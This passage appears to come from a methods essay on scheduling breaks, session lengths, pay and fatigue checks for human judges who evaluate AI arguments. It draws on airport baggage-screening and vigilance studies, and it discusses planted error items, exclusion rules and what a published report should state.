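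Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), airport screeners should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch, then spend at least ten minutes away from the images. They can do other work during that time, such as searching bags by hand, according to Buser's *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023). Buser adds that the limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance, not from studies of baggage screening.

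Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested the 20-minute limit. They had 71 professional screeners search images of cabin bags for an hour, then do it again three to five weeks later. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Neither group got worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, and both improved slightly after the first 20 minutes. Breaks had no detectable effect on performance, but the screeners who took them reported less distress at the end.

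This is good evidence that accuracy doesn't collapse after 20 minutes. It is weaker evidence that breaks don't improve accuracy, because a study of 71 people in two groups would usually miss an overall benefit of a third of a standard deviation. Threats were also far more common than in real baggage, with a gun, knife or bomb in at least one bag in eight.

The screeners changed how readily they flagged bags, whether or not they took breaks. After the first 20 minutes, they flagged bags more readily if half contained a threat and less readily if one in eight did. They then stayed at that level for the rest of the hour. The researchers had told them beforehand how common threats would be, so they apparently had to experience that rate before adjusting to it. Judges of AI arguments may need a similar period to adjust, which is a reason to give them practice cases with the same share of wrong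 arguments as the main test.

Two laboratory studies of much faster tasks are less reassuring. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* (McGarry, Neilson and colleagues, 2023), 32 volunteers watched a pressure gauge for half an hour, looked at pictures for just under six minutes, then watched the gauge for another ten. Their sensitivity fell during the half hour and was still below its starting level after the break. No group carried on without a break, so the break may have prevented a further fall. But it didn't restore people fully, whereas a half-hour break did for Mackworth's clock-watchers.

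In the other study, *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*, Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki had 45 students press a key for every digit except 3, at nearly one digit a second. Halfway through, some watched a landscape film for three minutes, some did a different test and the rest kept going. Accuracy fell significantly only among those who kept going. When the groups were compared directly, though, the film's advantage over carrying on could have been chance (p = 0.10), while the different test's advantage was just significant (p = 0.042). A change of task therefore did at least as well as a rest. Mind-wandering increased over time in all three groups.

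Reviews of many studies also find that breaks improve comfort more clearly than accuracy. *Give me a break!* combined 22 samples of people who took breaks of ten minutes or less. They felt more energetic and less tired, each by about a third of a standard deviation. Performance improved by 0.16 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and the estimate for demanding cognitive tasks was slightly negative (−0.09, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to 0.20).

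Wendsche, Lohmann-Haislah and Wegge (2016), in *The impact of supplementary short rest breaks on task performance*, were more optimistic. They pooled 11 samples in which an employer or experimenter scheduled the breaks. People got slightly more done (0.12 standard deviations), although the breaks used up 9% of their working time on average. Work quality also improved, by 0.23 standard deviations, but that result comes from only two studies, one of which followed seven surgeons and used their patients' urine production as one of its measures.

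Comfort still matters, because a judge who finds the work less of a strain may ask for another round when she needs one and is less likely to quit. Besides breaks, letting judges choose when to stop may help. In the four-month airport field study, screeners with the hour-long limit could stop when they liked, which may be why they reported no significantly greater distress than those on the usual 20 minutes. The task itself also affects comfort. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

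### A schedule to start from

The figures below are for cases that take about nine minutes each.

| Choice | Starting point | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 12 judges, 80 cases each, in two-hour stretches | The size follows from arithmetic |
| Continuous work | No new case after 50 minutes | Fair for screeners, none for judges; the hour is a convention |
| Breaks | Ten minutes, between cases | Good for comfort, weak for accuracy; the length is a convention |
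| Working day | Four hours of judging, six at most | One experiment supports six; four is a convention |
| Pay | By the hour, including breaks | Fair, but from other tasks |

The pilot should run past the planned limit, because a study that stops everyone after an hour can't show what happens in the second hour. With 12 judges who each decide 40 cases in first hours and 40 in second hours, the experimenter has 480 verdicts of each kind. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error on the difference is

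1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 480) ≈ 5 percentage points.

If the pilot finds no fall, a true fall of up to about five points is still plausible. That result would rule out a collapse in the second hour but not a slow decline, so measurement should continue in the main study. The margin would be somewhat wider if some judges tire much more than others. Judges also have slightly more practice by the second hour, which improves their verdicts, and randomly timed breaks would correct for this. The pilot takes 144 hours of judging, or about $5,000 in wages at $35 an hour.

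An hour of continuous work is a cautious limit. Screeners in the laboratory kept up their performance for that long, and the people who scored English-language recordings for Ling and colleagues were accurate in two-hour stretches. The argument for a shorter limit is mostly about comfort, since screeners in the field study thought about 32 minutes was ideal. Nothing in these studies suggests that performance changes at 60 minutes, so an experimenter whose pilot shows no decline could reasonably extend the limit to 90.

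Breaks should come between cases. Wendsche and colleagues cite studies in which employees found frequent breaks disruptive because they had to stop before reaching a goal. A judge who stops mid-debate also has to reread the arguments or rely on memory when she returns. If judges start no new case after 50 minutes, most sessions will end close to the hour.

That rule depends on the clock because judges who got a break after every six cases could reach it sooner by rushing. The software should also keep the next case hidden until the break is over, so that judges can't put off long transcripts, as the parole judges may have done with long cases.

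The right length for a break is mostly guesswork. In the studies Wendsche and colleagues collected, a typical break lasted five minutes and came about every 55 minutes. Early laboratory work by Graf suggested that when breaks take up 5% to 10% of working time, people get enough extra done to make up for the time lost. Ten minutes an hour is more than that. One reason for the extra time is that performance improved more in studies with longer breaks, according to *Give me a break!*, although those studies also differed in other ways. Another is that a six-minute break did not fully restore the people watching the gauge.

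The daily limit has the least evidence behind it. The six-hour figure comes from the experiment by Ling and colleagues, which used a task that is probably less tiring than judging debates. The only drawback of a four-hour limit is that judging takes more days. For example, the 47 cases in the main test by Khan and colleagues would take two days instead of one.

Judges should be paid by the hour so that they have no financial reason to hurry. At $5.25 per verdict, a judge who spent nine minutes on each would earn $35 an hour, but one who spent six would earn $52.50. Wendsche and colleagues cite a large analysis in which time pressure made people faster but less accurate on perceptual and cognitive tasks. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organizations replace volume targets with rewards for careful oversight. Hourly pay gives judges a reason to work slowly, but that harms the budget more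 than the data. The pay should also cover breaks, or some judges will skip them.

Judges should be free to stop early if they feel unwell or exhausted, and the experimenter should record when and why they stop. An experiment designed to measure fatigue has to set how long judges work, though, and should count early stopping as a result.

### What the warning signs miss

A supervisor may want to know during a session whether a judge is getting tired. Five signs are easy to record, but each can also have causes other than fatigue.

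| Sign | What it may reveal | What it misses | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time per case | Skimming | A judge who stares at the page without following it | Practice |
| Shorter written reasons | Less thought about the verdict | Stock phrases of the usual length | Learning to be concise |
| Fewer rounds requested | Saving effort | Lazy questions, and any decline when the number of rounds is fixed | Learning when another round won't help |
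| Long runs of identical verdicts | Choosing one side by habit | Random guessing | Chance, or a change in the mix of cases |
| Missed planted items | Lower accuracy on known errors | Errors unlike the planted ones | Chance, when there are few items |

Time per case is the easiest sign to record and one of the easiest to misread. The Setswana annotators made their biggest gain in speed while their agreement held steady. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a better check, which is whether people take longer on more complex material. A judge who reads properly should spend more time on a 900-word transcript than on a 450-word one. Practice will make her faster on both, but if the difference disappears, she has probably stopped reading the longer transcripts to the end.

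The content of a judge's written reasons is more informative than their length. A tired judge can still produce 80 words about how one side "made a more convincing case", or paste in a paragraph from a chatbot. If judges have to give the losing side's best point, a second person can check the answer against the transcript. Nobody seems to have tested how well the length or content of these reasons predicts wrong verdicts.

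A judge who starts requesting fewer rounds may be getting worse or better at deciding when to stop, because judges in the study by Michael and colleagues sometimes stopped too early and sometimes went on too long. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. In a debate, the equivalent would be checking whether a judge still asks for another round when she is 60% confident, even if she no longer does at 90%. This proposal has not been tested.

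Runs of identical verdicts look more suspicious than they are. If the software randomly puts the correct answer first or second, a careful judge who decides 20 debates has a 46% chance of choosing the same position at least five times in a row. A run of at least eight is stronger evidence of a problem, since the chance of one is only about 5%. In consultancy, where the judge accepts or rejects the AI's answer, long runs of acceptance are normal if the AI is usually right.

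These signs become less reliable if judges have a reason to manipulate them, a risk that Mitchell and colleagues also raise. A judge who knows that quick verdicts trigger a warning can leave the page open without reading it. The records are also a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could later use them for performance reviews. It is fairer to tell judges what the software records, and safer not to base pay on it. The supervisor can then use time, reasons, rounds and runs to decide which cases need a second look, without treating any of these signs as proof of a mistake.

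### How much planted items can show

Only one of the five signs, missed planted items, measures accuracy directly. It may be the only direct evidence of accuracy when someone supervises a deployed AI without an answer key.

The difficulty is that a judge sees very few. If a session contains four planted errors and the judge misses each with probability m, the chance that she misses at least two is

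1 − (1 − m)⁴ − 4m(1 − m)³.

If a session contains four known errors, a good judge who misses 20% of errors has an 18% chance of missing at least two, and a poor judge who misses 40% has a 52% chance. A supervisor who flagged anyone who missed two or more would therefore overlook the poor judge about half the time. If one judge in ten is poor, about three-quarters of the judges flagged in a single session would be good ones.

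Pooling ten sessions works much better.

| Planted errors the judge misses | Chance of 2 or more misses in one session (4 items) | Chance of 13 or more misses in ten sessions (40 items) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 4% |
| 40% | 52% | 87% |

These figures assume that the judge's ability stays the same over the ten sessions. If she was fine for seven and exhausted for three, the change will be harder to see in the total.

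Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. With so few items, the response should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. Two misses are enough to justify a break, since an unnecessary one wastes only ten minutes, but not to justify retraining a judge, let alone dismissing one.

The supervisor should also be careful about concluding that the break worked. When a good judge happens to miss two or more of her four planted errors, she has missed 54% of them on average. In her next session she will miss about 20%, her usual rate, with or without a break. To learn whether breaks help, the supervisor would have to give them to a random half of the flagged judges.

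Researchers can answer questions about the schedule sooner if they pool results across judges. Suppose 20 judges each work four sessions, with one planted error in the first hour and one in the last. That gives 80 planted errors in each of those hours. If the share missed rises from 20% to 40%, the difference is nearly three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. Detecting a rise of only five percentage points would take more than 1,000 planted errors in each of those hours, just as detecting a five-point fall in accuracy takes more than 1,000 verdicts.

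Airports have far more data, but measuring one screener reliably still takes time. Buser analyzed over 1.2 million responses by 728 screeners to fake threats to find out how many a screener must see before her hit rate is reliable. Reliability was measured as the correlation between hit rates from two equally large sets of a screener's responses. About 100 fake threats gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough first indication. Buser recommends at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory training.

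The standard formula for how reliability grows with the number of items n is

R = n × r / [1 + (n − 1) × r],

where r is the reliability of a single item. Buser found that it described the airport data well. A reliability of 0.7 at 100 items implies that r is about 0.023. At that value, four items have a reliability of only 0.09, and reaching 0.8 takes about 170 items. A judge who sees four planted items per session would need 43 sessions.

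Judges could need more or fewer test items than screeners, because the number depends on how much people differ. At the same airport, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 92 fake threats in the first half-year and 205 in the eighth. Screeners had become better at spotting the fakes and more similar in performance, so it took more fakes to tell them apart. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* describes a related problem with laboratory vigilance tests, which are less reliable than faster-paced tests because targets appear so rarely.

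A supervisor can't simply plant items at the rate airports do. Fake threats appeared in 2.9% of the images at the airport in Buser's study. At that rate, a judge who takes nine minutes per case would see about one planted item every five hours. Planting four items in a four-hour day would make them about 15% of the work, which takes time from ordinary cases and may also change how judges behave. If a deployed AI is wrong 5% of the time, adding 15 planted errors to 85 ordinary cases raises the share of wrong answers to about 19%. A judge who sees that mix may reject answers more readily than she would without the planted items. If she does, her hit rate on planted items won't show how well she catches errors once the planting stops.

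Easy planted items can make a short test more useful. Suppose that an attentive judge misses 5% of obvious errors, such as a quotation that says the opposite of what the advocate claims, while a judge who has stopped reading misses 40%. If each session contains four such errors, the attentive judge would miss two or more in about 1% of sessions, and the other judge would do so in about 52%. However, these items reveal only gross inattention, so a judge who catches all of them may still be missing subtle errors.

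Planted items also have to resemble real ones. Buser cites a study in which a third of the fake threats looked unrealistic, so screeners could have recognized them as fakes. Even so, screeners who caught more of the fake threats also did better in 1,194 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. The screeners caught about 80% of those items, a smaller share than they caught of the fake threats. For AI arguments, the best planted errors are probably real mistakes that the same AI made earlier and experts have since confirmed. The supervisor should regularly replace some of these errors, as Buser recommends for fake threats, and should also plant correct arguments, because otherwise a judge who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

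### What to do with suspect verdicts

Experimenters should write down their rules for excluding verdicts that look careless before anyone sees the results. One rule might exclude verdicts from judges who read faster than 400 words a minute, the limit that Liu and colleagues used. For a 900-word transcript, that would exclude any verdict given in under two and a quarter minutes.

Rules that remove judges for low accuracy are the most dangerous, because they can make long sessions look less harmful than they are. Suppose 100 judges work long sessions and all have a true accuracy of 70%. Each decides 20 cases, and the experimenter removes everyone who scores below 60%. This removes about 11 judges, purely because of bad luck, and the rest average 72.3%. Another 100 judges work short sessions and have a true accuracy of 80%. The same rule removes only one, and the rest average 80.3%. The measured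 harm from long sessions is now eight points instead of ten.

In practice the bias would often be larger, because the rule also removes the judges who tire most, much as dropout does. Chen and colleagues, for example, excluded two students whose accuracy was below 60% and a third who gave no responses in the second half of the task. Such exclusions are common, and the students may simply not have been trying. But a person who stops responding halfway through a test of sustained attention may also be the clearest case of the decline the test is meant to measure. With only 13 to 17 people left in each group, three exclusions could affect the results.

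Testing judges on separate cases before assigning them to schedules is safer. Removing weak judges at that stage changes who the results apply to, but it can't favor one schedule over another. Once the work has started, an experiment on session length should keep everyone in its main analysis, including people who rush, since the schedule may be causing them to rush. Excluding rushed verdicts is less risky in a comparison of debate with consultancy, but if judges find consultancy more tiring and rush it more often, the exclusion will remove more of consultancy's worst verdicts.

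Either way, readers need to see the results with and without the exclusions. *Give me a break!* reports both for studies with extreme results. One study of performance had found a gain of 3.85 standard deviations, against 0.16 for the other studies combined. With that study included, the confidence interval for the average gain ran from −0.14 to 0.86. Without it, the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.37. Both intervals include zero, so the conclusion that breaks had no significant effect on performance doesn't depend on the exclusion. Publishing both mattered because the researchers had decided to drop an extreme study only if it substantially changed the results.

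When there is no answer key, a rested judge can decide suspect cases again. She should not see the original verdict or know which cases are suspect, and the batch should include ordinary cases for comparison. Disagreement between the two judges is a blunt measure, however. If both are right 84% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on

1 − (0.84² + 0.16²) ≈ 27%

of debates. If the first judge's accuracy falls to 76%, they will disagree on about 32%. An eight-point loss of accuracy thus shows up as a five-point rise in disagreement, and it takes several hundred second verdicts to detect one. Where the verdicts serve as training labels, a third judge can settle the disagreements. In a study of fatigue, the original verdicts have to stay in the analysis, or the repairs will hide the damage.

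Finally, other researchers can only look for fatigue in a study if they know how people worked. A published report should give

- the typical and longest stretch of work without a break, and who decided when to stop,
- the number of cases and hours per day,
- how the judges were paid and whether they got feedback,
- the number of judges and verdicts excluded from each group, with the reasons, and
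- accuracy and time per case by minutes since the last break.

A sentence or two can cover much of this, as in this invented example: "Judges worked for a median of 52 minutes between breaks (maximum 74) and decided at most 26 cases a day. We excluded 14 verdicts from long sessions and five from short ones because of reading speed." The data file should also contain an anonymous code for each judge and the start and end times of every case. If exact times might identify someone, the file can instead give minutes since the start of the session and since the last break.
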